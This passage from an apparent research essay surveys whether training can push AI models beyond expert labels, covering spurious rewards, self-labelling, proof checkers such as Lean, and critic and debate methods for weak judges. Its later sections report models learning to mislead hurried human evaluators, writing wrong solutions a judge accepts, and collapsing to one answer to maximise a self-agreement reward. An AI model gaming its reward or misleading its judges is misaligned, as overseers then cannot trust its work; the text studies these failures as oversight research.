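A coin toss carries no information about which attempts are right, so the 21.4-point gain can't have come from the labels. Shao and colleagues traced some of it to a pattern of reasoning learned in pretraining. In 65% of its answers, the model reasoned by writing Python code, which it couldn't run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, switching entirely to code would raise overall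 accuracy by 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%, so the shift to code can explain about half of the gain from random rewards.

Researchers disagree about how random rewards strengthen a useful habit. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to a cap that the training algorithm puts on each update, which favours whatever the model was already inclined to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), by other researchers, argues that the cap's influence is too small to explain it, and that a strong model instead makes fewer mistakes for a random reward to reinforce, so the training does less damage.

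Part of the gain may also reflect a poor starting point. In a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the same model before training when given a few worked examples in its prompt.

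### Where the gains disappear

Shao and colleagues repeated their experiments on Llama models and on OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Random rewards either barely changed these models' performance or made it worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than any of the models, rewards that didn't use correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewards based on correct answers did clearly better.

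Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after Qwen's release, its completion rate was zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these problems, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its accuracy.

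Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, agree that Qwen's training data included some of the tests but disagree that this explains the gains. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic, including a task with newly defined operations that were not in either model's training data. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model and task | Before training | Correct rewards, full training set | One example | Random rewards |
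|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, new operations | 27.2 | 82.4 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen, logic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 0.8 | 10.2 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 30.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama, new operations | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama, logic puzzles | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Both models gained from one example and from random rewards on the new operations, so the effect doesn't require memorised test questions. The researchers argue that it depends on whether the model can already solve the task in a few attempts. The models mostly couldn't do this on the logic puzzles, where only correct rewards on a full training set produced large gains. Training on one example scored low on the puzzles partly because the models never solved the chosen puzzle and so received no signal from it. When the researchers chose puzzles that the models sometimes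 solved, the models improved on others of the same type but not on different types.

How much a model gains from correct or random rewards also depends on how far its earlier training has progressed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained saved snapshots of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems. A snapshot from early in pretraining gained almost nothing even with correct rewards. One from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 percentage points with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. The next stage, mid-training, uses more carefully chosen and task-focused text. A snapshot from five billion tokens into that stage started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards.

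The results behind that average depended a lot on luck. Four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the rest gained little or nothing. Across the 12 mid-training snapshots, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points for only three snapshots.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run went above 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, but it tells the model which of its abilities to use. In this case a label only has to identify the task, and the instruction already did that.

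Given these results, a higher score after training on expert labels is weak evidence that the labels taught the model anything, because random labels might have raised it too. But when the model did not already have the ability ready to use, correct labels helped far more than random ones, and they mattered most in experiments on tasks new to the model. Work at the frontier of a field presumably resembles the logic puzzles more than MATH-500.

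### New abilities or more reliable ones

If labels mostly elicit abilities a model already has, reinforcement learning might never take the model beyond what it learned in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing trained models with their base models over many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right.

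On every test in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens to hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of one mathematics test than its trained version. In one training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

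An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and training raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%. But given 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first and never solves the second.

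Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. They checked by hand that the base models were not just guessing. One base model gave sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems it solved. They also found that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself. Training a Qwen model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did widen its range, but that requires a better teacher, which a developer at the frontier doesn't have.

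Many attempts are useful only to someone who can pick out the right one. If a proof checker or test suite can do this, a base model with enough computing power may be as good as a trained model. Otherwise, a correct answer among 127 wrong ones is of little use, and people mostly want training to make the model usually answer correctly. Whether training has added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable also depends on the number of attempts, *k*. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, random typing would eventually produce any solution, so every ability is "already present" if *k* is large enough.

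Some researchers accept Yue and colleagues' result but dispute that the limit is permanent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes it to the lack of any training signal from problems that no attempt solves, which are the ones that would require something new. The paper proposes a curriculum to get past this. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved problems on which its base model failed however many attempts it had. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

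Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that training can both make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve and extend what it can solve. After training on eight problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 with one attempt but only 2.6 with 16, so nearly all of the one-attempt gain came from problems the base model could already solve within 16 attempts. On the much harder 2024 AIME, it gained 7.3 points with one attempt and 16.7 with 16. Training therefore extended what the model could solve within 16 attempts, though the base model might have caught up after several hundred.

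Mao and colleagues trained two snapshots of OLMo that both scored 3.5%, using the same correct rewards. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. A model's score before training is thus a poor measure of how much training can improve it, and so is any single figure for its "existing" ability.

Tests that combine skills come closest to settling the matter. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave a model chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems when the model's fine-tuning examples had included chains of two. Without those examples, the model learned nothing from reinforcement learning, although it could solve each problem separately. The paper notes that an earlier study found reinforcement learning could teach such combinations from the separate skills alone. In *How Does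 RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models trained on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, solved larger puzzles whose solutions had structures they had not seen in training, though some structures remained difficult.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning can extend and recombine skills, but it is doubtful that it can create one from nothing. A model that surpasses people by recombining human skills would still be superhuman. The experiments all used small models, so they provide little evidence about very long training of the largest ones.

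### Grading easy problems and solving hard ones

The experiments on chains suggest that developers could work around the shortage of experts by labeling only problems easy enough for people to grade, if the model generalizes to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using questions ranging from third-grade science to university level and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. They point out that hard questions also cost more to label and are mislabeled more often, so a developer who cares only about hard problems may still do better to buy easy labels.

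Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, instead trained a reward model to judge solution steps at the three easier levels of a mathematics benchmark, then used it to score attempts at the two harder levels. A model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% on MATH-500 when the reward model chose the best of 1,024 attempts at each problem, with no human labels on the hard levels. The score is far out of date, but the method matters for superhuman systems because a grader that works on problems harder than those it learned from could judge work that no human expert can.

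The later experiments show the same transfer in reinforcement learning. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems into two-step problems and trained models on those as well. On three-step problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% with this training and 40% without it. The gain was 27 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model, 10 for a 14-billion model and 20 for a 30-billion model.

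Easy labels fail when the hard task needs something the easy one does not. The model in *Select and Improve* could not generalize from single links to chains, and the models of Wu, Wang and colleagues could not generalize from one type of logic puzzle to another. When the jump is from one step to three, a developer can include a few two-step examples, but nobody knows what the intermediate examples would be for a jump from existing mathematics to a new branch. In all these tests, the hard tasks were hard for the model, and the researchers had the answers.

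### Labels from the model itself

Some methods dispense with outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for the set of labels that a pretrained model finds most coherent. A set scores highly if the model can predict each label from all the others:

score = α × (sum over examples of log P(label | question, all other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

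Two different answers to the same sum, for example, contradict each other if both are labelled "correct". The weight α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. The search begins with a few randomly labelled examples and adds others one at a time, giving each the label the model predicts. It repairs contradictions and keeps mostly changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the resulting labelled examples.

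Training a model on its own labels worked as well as training on correct labels, and better than training on labels from crowd workers, for checking school mathematics, spotting common misconceptions and judging chatbot answers. The method was also tested on guessing an author's gender from a piece of writing, a task at which models already beat people. People were right about 60% of the time, and the model trained on its own labels about 80%. This elicited a superhuman ability without a superhuman supervisor, though pretraining had already supplied the ability.

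The method can find only concepts that stand out to the model. When the goal was to prefer poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance, because nothing in the model makes that preference more coherent than any other. Coherent labels can also be false, because labels that agree with a false belief common in the pretraining text will predict one another very well.

Majority voting, which uses a model's own most common answer as the training label, depends on what the model can already do. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way for 30 steps, directly on the test questions. It gained 21.3 points on MATH-500, where the most common of 16 answers was correct 54% of the time before training, but only 0.3 points on logic puzzles, where that figure was 2%.

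A worse problem is that models can collapse during long training. When Rahman and colleagues used a model's current answers to define the labels, only the mathematically specialised Qwen models improved. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved in science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving the same answer to every question, so all its attempts agreed and each earned the full reward. For example, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

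Training was even less stable when it rewarded the model's confidence in its own words instead of its agreement with itself. Training then collapsed in every setting, after only about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in mathematics.

Shao and colleagues avoided this collapse in their majority-vote experiment by taking the votes once, from the untrained model. The model then can't change the labels by changing its answers, but the labels also keep all of the untrained model's mistakes and don't improve as the model learns. Updating the votes allows improvement but risks collapse, which can't be detected from the training reward because the reward rises while the answers get worse.

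## Automatic checkers and assisted judges

A model that supplies its own labels can earn the full reward by giving every question the same answer. A program that applies fixed rules prevents this, because the model cannot change the rules. Such programs are the main challenge to the ceiling argument's Premise 3, which holds that nothing can replace people who can judge a task. Another challenge comes from methods that help a weak judge, human or machine, grade work it could not grade alone.

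### Games with only the rules

AlphaGo, which the London laboratory DeepMind built and which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating people. Its developers trained a network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from strong players' games, then improved it by having it play against copies of itself. For AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, they left out the human games. The program had the rules of Go, started with random moves and learned by *self-play*, which works as follows.

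1. A network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability p. It also gives an estimate v, between −1 and 1, of how well the player to move will do.
2. Before each move, the program searches through many possible continuations, using the network to choose which ones to explore. The search produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends. The rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
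4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where the sum runs over the possible moves.

The term (z − v)² pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the sum pulls its initial move probabilities towards those from the search. If the network gives a good move a 20% probability and the search raises this to 70%, training moves the network towards 70% without anyone labelling the move as good or bad, and the next search starts from a better guess.

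After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained the same network architecture on human games for comparison. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught one was playing better within a day.

Unlike most tasks, Go always gives a program a signal to learn from, because every game has a winner even if both sides play at random. A model trying to prove a theorem has no opponent and may fail every time, so it needs a large supply of theorems that it can prove some of the time.

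### AlphaProof

Lean is a formal language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step without a stored answer or an expert. People have written few proofs in Lean, however, so a model can't learn much by imitating them.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi through self-play. The developers fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. For each formal statement, AlphaProof then searched possible proof steps for a proof or disproof. Whenever Lean verified one, training reinforced the steps that had led to it, and the improved model went on to harder problems, in a process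 that ran for weeks.

The methods paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. According to a press release about it, Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025), the system trained on 80 million formal statements. If these all came from the million problems, each problem yielded about 80 versions. Many translations were presumably wrong, but that does little harm in training. For example, a translation that leaves out the condition that a number is positive is a different and possibly false statement. If it is false, the model can still learn from disproving it, so nobody has to check 80 million translations.

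In an exam, by contrast, the model must solve the problems the examiners set. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

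During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of the problems and kept training on them until it found a full solution. The variations served as intermediate steps that people labelling easy problems would otherwise have to supply. But some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, and 58 of the 609 contestants won gold. AlphaProof was therefore not superhuman at competition mathematics, and the *Nature* paper describes limits on other kinds of difficult problem.

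*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that two later Lean-based systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, and that a third, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled questions that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The results differ in how people came to trust them.

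| Result | Announced | How people or programs checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | May | Nine mathematicians worked through the proof |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | July | A short calculation |
| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | September | Lean proof |
| Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | October | Lean proof |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | October | Lean proof |
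| Existence of pure Yang–Mills theory | October | Lean proof, whose statement five physicists checked |

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction uses ideas from algebraic number theory that specialists knew well but had not applied to this problem. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, nine mathematicians including Sawin, were able to judge the proof even though nobody in their field had been able to find it. They published a shorter and slightly more general version that they had verified themselves.

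According to the Jacobian conjecture, a map built from polynomials can be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. To confirm a counterexample, one only has to compute the determinant and show that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the one found with Anthropic's model Fable was very quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Any competent student could do this check and label the counterexample correct.

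Few results are this easy to check, and by October there were too many results for experts to read. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of results from one internal model, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them, using an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result.

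Many, but not all, of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without might contain errors. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the three manuscripts soon withdrawn came from a group without Lean proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that in an earlier Google DeepMind project, people graded 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". At that rate, an expert without a checker would have to read about 15 proofs to find a good one.

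The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time. OpenAI's model found a faster method on 16 October, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the proof a day later, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Two of the people who formulated the hypothesis organised a review with a third expert. They asked that nobody treat their participation as certification.

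On these particular problems, AI systems did better than any human had, because the results were new. Some were probably within human reach. Mathematicians were already closing in on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Yang–Mills proof builds on work by the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. A system that can do the work of ten such specialists is still superhuman by the usual measure, because only one existed.

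### What the laboratories have said about training

AlphaProof learned mathematics from Lean, but the laboratories' statements don't show that other models whose proofs pass Lean did too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described how an internal version of its Astra model solved ten problems. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote Lean versions only afterwards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* quotes OpenAI as saying that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was "subsequently verified in Lean", so there too Lean checked a finished argument.

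OpenAI described the model behind the unit distance result as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor built to search through proof strategies. A year earlier, another OpenAI model had scored 35 of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Alexander Wei, who worked on that model, credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computing power while the model answers (Analytics Insight, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI said that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*).

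None of this shows which rewards the models received. The rewards could have come from stored answers, Lean, other models, human experts or some mixture of these. An advisory panel of mathematicians asked laboratories to publish the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, but those details would not identify the source of the rewards either.

The results contradict the argument's conclusion for mathematics, because training did not stall near the level of the best experts, whatever the labels were. But they don't establish how much of the gain came from automatic checks. AlphaProof is better evidence on this point because its developers have said where its reward came from, though it performed only at the level of a silver medallist.

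### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what people intended. Small conventions can change its meaning. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. The familiar identity "a − b + b = a" is therefore false for natural numbers, since 3 − 5 + 5 gives 5.

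Sometimes the original question is unclear too. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes the first Erdős problem that AI solved for which no earlier human solution was found. In January 2026, a system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The website that lists the problem worded it vaguely at the time, and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. Lean could check a proof of one reading of the problem, but not whether that reading was the right one.

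A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof therefore doesn't verify the 166 pages that mathematicians have been trying to read. The two versions differ less for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

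The Yang–Mills result shows how people and a checker can divide the work. The Lean proof is about a million lines long, and the written proof is 1,147 pages. The five physicists on OpenAI's review committee said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Instead, they checked that the formal statement matched the problem, which is a far smaller job that people can do without being able to find or even follow the proof.

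Experts still have to judge whether a theorem settles the intended problem, and they can disagree. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. He objects to the theorem's statement rather than its proof, so no proof checker could resolve his objection.

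A checker also doesn't measure whether a proof is worth reading. The mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano said the paper "is not written for humans". Rewarding a model only for valid proofs doesn't train it to write clear ones. Developers who want proofs that teach people something still need labels from people who can tell when they have learned it.

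### Work that no program can check

Rules settle more questions in mathematics and programming than in most fields. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists summaries of long documents, open-ended research and decisions that trade off competing values as tasks where nobody has the correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that creative writing and experimental design lag behind the fields with checkers, and that training there still relies heavily on human experts or on ratings by other models.

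In law, medicine, strategy and economic policy, real-world outcomes often come too slowly to train on, and they reflect luck as well as judgement. R1-Zero's developers could grade 16 attempts at a question in moments, but grading 16 treatment plans by their results would require trying all 16 on patients. Even then, a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway.

Old records help only partly. A developer can hide the outcome of a past case and ask the model to predict it, which yields a correct label immediately. However, the records cover only what people actually did. If every patient in the files received the standard drug, the files don't show whether a different drug proposed by the model would have worked. The more a model's decisions differ from those of human experts, the less useful the experts' records are for evaluating them, which limits the records' value for training a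 superhuman model.

### A critic for the judge

Developers can't always replace the judge with a program, so they have tried helping the judge. The simplest way is a *critique*, in which a model points out what is wrong with an answer. The judge then has to check one alleged flaw instead of searching for flaws unaided. DeepSeek's meta-verifier and the protocol of Marro and colleagues both use this idea. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models also reported flaws that weren't there.

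Their own test measured how well a weaker model could judge whether a stronger model's answers were correct. In one condition, *consultancy*, the strong model simply argued for its answer. In the other, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic, who could agree or disagree with the answer, and the two then argued their positions. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A program could check the answers to all of them, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

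| Strong model | Judge | Questions | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
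| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

A critic helped three of the five judges and made no real difference to the others. The gap in problem-solving ability between the strong model and the judge doesn't explain this pattern, because the strong model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its judge in both the first and second rows for code, but only one of those judges benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. The judges that gained nothing had critics no better than themselves, and they checked the answers much less often after seeing a critique.

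Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. It helped mainly by making judges accept wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Elasky and colleagues think this kind of error is more important to prevent, because accepting a wrong answer rewards a model for bad reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That is reasonable when the model often finds right answers, but if it finds a new and better answer only once in a thousand attempts, rejecting that attempt removes the only signal it could have learned from.

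A critic can also mislead. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports results for the same three pairs of models on code. With the gpt-oss pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it recognised) was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. With the larger Qwen pair, it fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Some of the drop is probably because the questions the critic gets wrong are harder. The judge and critic in each pair also came from the same family of models, so they may have shared blind spots.

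The condition that the critic must be better than the judge should be easy to meet when humans judge superhuman models. Checking the critic's claims is likely to be harder, and a person who can't check a claim has to take the critic's word for it. All five pairs worked on questions whose answers a program could check. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that the same pattern holds for questions whose answers a program can't check.

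### Debate as a source of labels

In a *debate*, two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, suppose a proof has 1,024 steps, one of them wrong, and its author must state what has been established at the halfway point. The opponent picks the half that contains the error, then the half of that half, and so on. After ten choices, the judge has to check only the one remaining step, instead of up to 1,024.

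This fails if neither debater can find the faulty step. An argument may look sound at every point and still reach a false conclusion, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Theorists have designed versions of debate to deal with it, but most experiments, including Elasky and colleagues', used simpler ones. Debate has helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, and has helped less, or not at all, when the judge could read the text. This suggests that some of the early gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better judgement.

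*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combined debate with the experimental design of Burns and colleagues. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 14 billion. For each question, two copies of the larger model debated for three turns, one arguing that a proposed answer was right and the other that it was wrong. The researchers added the transcript to the question and fine-tuned four copies of the smaller model on correct labels, each with transcripts from a different run of the debate. They then averaged the four copies' predictions on new questions and trained the larger model on those averages as labels.

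| Test | Weak supervisor (%) | Student, plain fine-tuning (%) | Student, debate (%) | Strong ceiling (%) | PGR, plain | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Reading with common sense | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Chatbot preferences | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

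The high PGRs come from gaps of only 2 to 4 percentage points, and debate added between 0.6 and 1.1 points of accuracy over plain fine-tuning. On chatbot preferences, even the strong ceiling was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so the PGR of 0.70 there means very little. The more persuasive result is that debate also beat consultancy on all four tests, which suggests that the opposing argument helped. The small model still needed correct labels for its own training, and these would not exist for a task nobody can judge.

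### Splitting a task into parts

Christiano and colleagues' iterated amplification helps the judge in another way, by splitting a hard question into easier ones. But if a person judges 20 parts and is right about each 95% of the time, independently, the chance of getting all 20 right is only 36%. Someone also has to check that good answers to the parts combine into a good answer to the whole, which may be the hardest step for a transit system or an economic policy.

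Formal mathematics, where splitting has worked on the largest scale, avoids both problems because Lean checks each part and whether the parts fit together. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes how Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean code to verify Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work on packing spheres. For spheres in eight dimensions, Gauss worked from a *blueprint*, a plan people prepared to guide the formal proof. For 24 dimensions, it started from the original paper without one.

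*LeanMarathon* reports a smaller test on two research papers about Erdős problems. Its system formalized all seven target theorems in Lean without gaps, in about 27,000 lines. Aristotle, the commercial system that had proved Erdős problem 728, failed on both papers after tens of hours. Length evidently remains an obstacle for some systems even when Lean checks every step.

These tests provide little evidence about work that has no checker. People would have to judge the parts of that work and how they fit together. Debate reduces this burden because the judge looks only at the part under dispute, but it depends on a critic to find that part.

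### Models that learn to convince the judge

In the tests of critiques and debate described so far, no model trained for long on the judge's verdicts. In actual training, a model would, and it would learn whatever wins the judge's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards modelled on human approval. People then had only a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

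If approval is the reward and people can't see the mistakes, a model can raise its reward by making mistakes harder to see. This is a challenge to assisted judging and to RLHF generally. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whichever answers people approve of.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, to test whether the problem came from hurried judges and an imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. A model earned this reward only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness improved and the side effects were smaller, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators who found the explanations unconvincing often said they were unsure. Approval was therefore an unreliable guide to correctness, since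 people could be persuaded by worse answers and remain unpersuaded by better ones. The unreadable Navier–Stokes paper is a similar case on a much larger scale.

Another reply is to train a critic alongside the model to expose convincing mistakes. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge had no access to the correct answers and was not updated during training.

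1. The model, in the role of Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of Bob, writes a critique of at most 150 words.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

When the model trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

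| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Burns and colleagues' PGR measures the gap from the supervisor's own score instead. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, and the model it trained solved about three quarters. The PGR is 0.76 with the critic and 0.56 without.

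The critic mainly improved stability, which matters because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The model learned to exploit a still weaker judge faster, but an extra round in which Alice replied to Bob made up for this.

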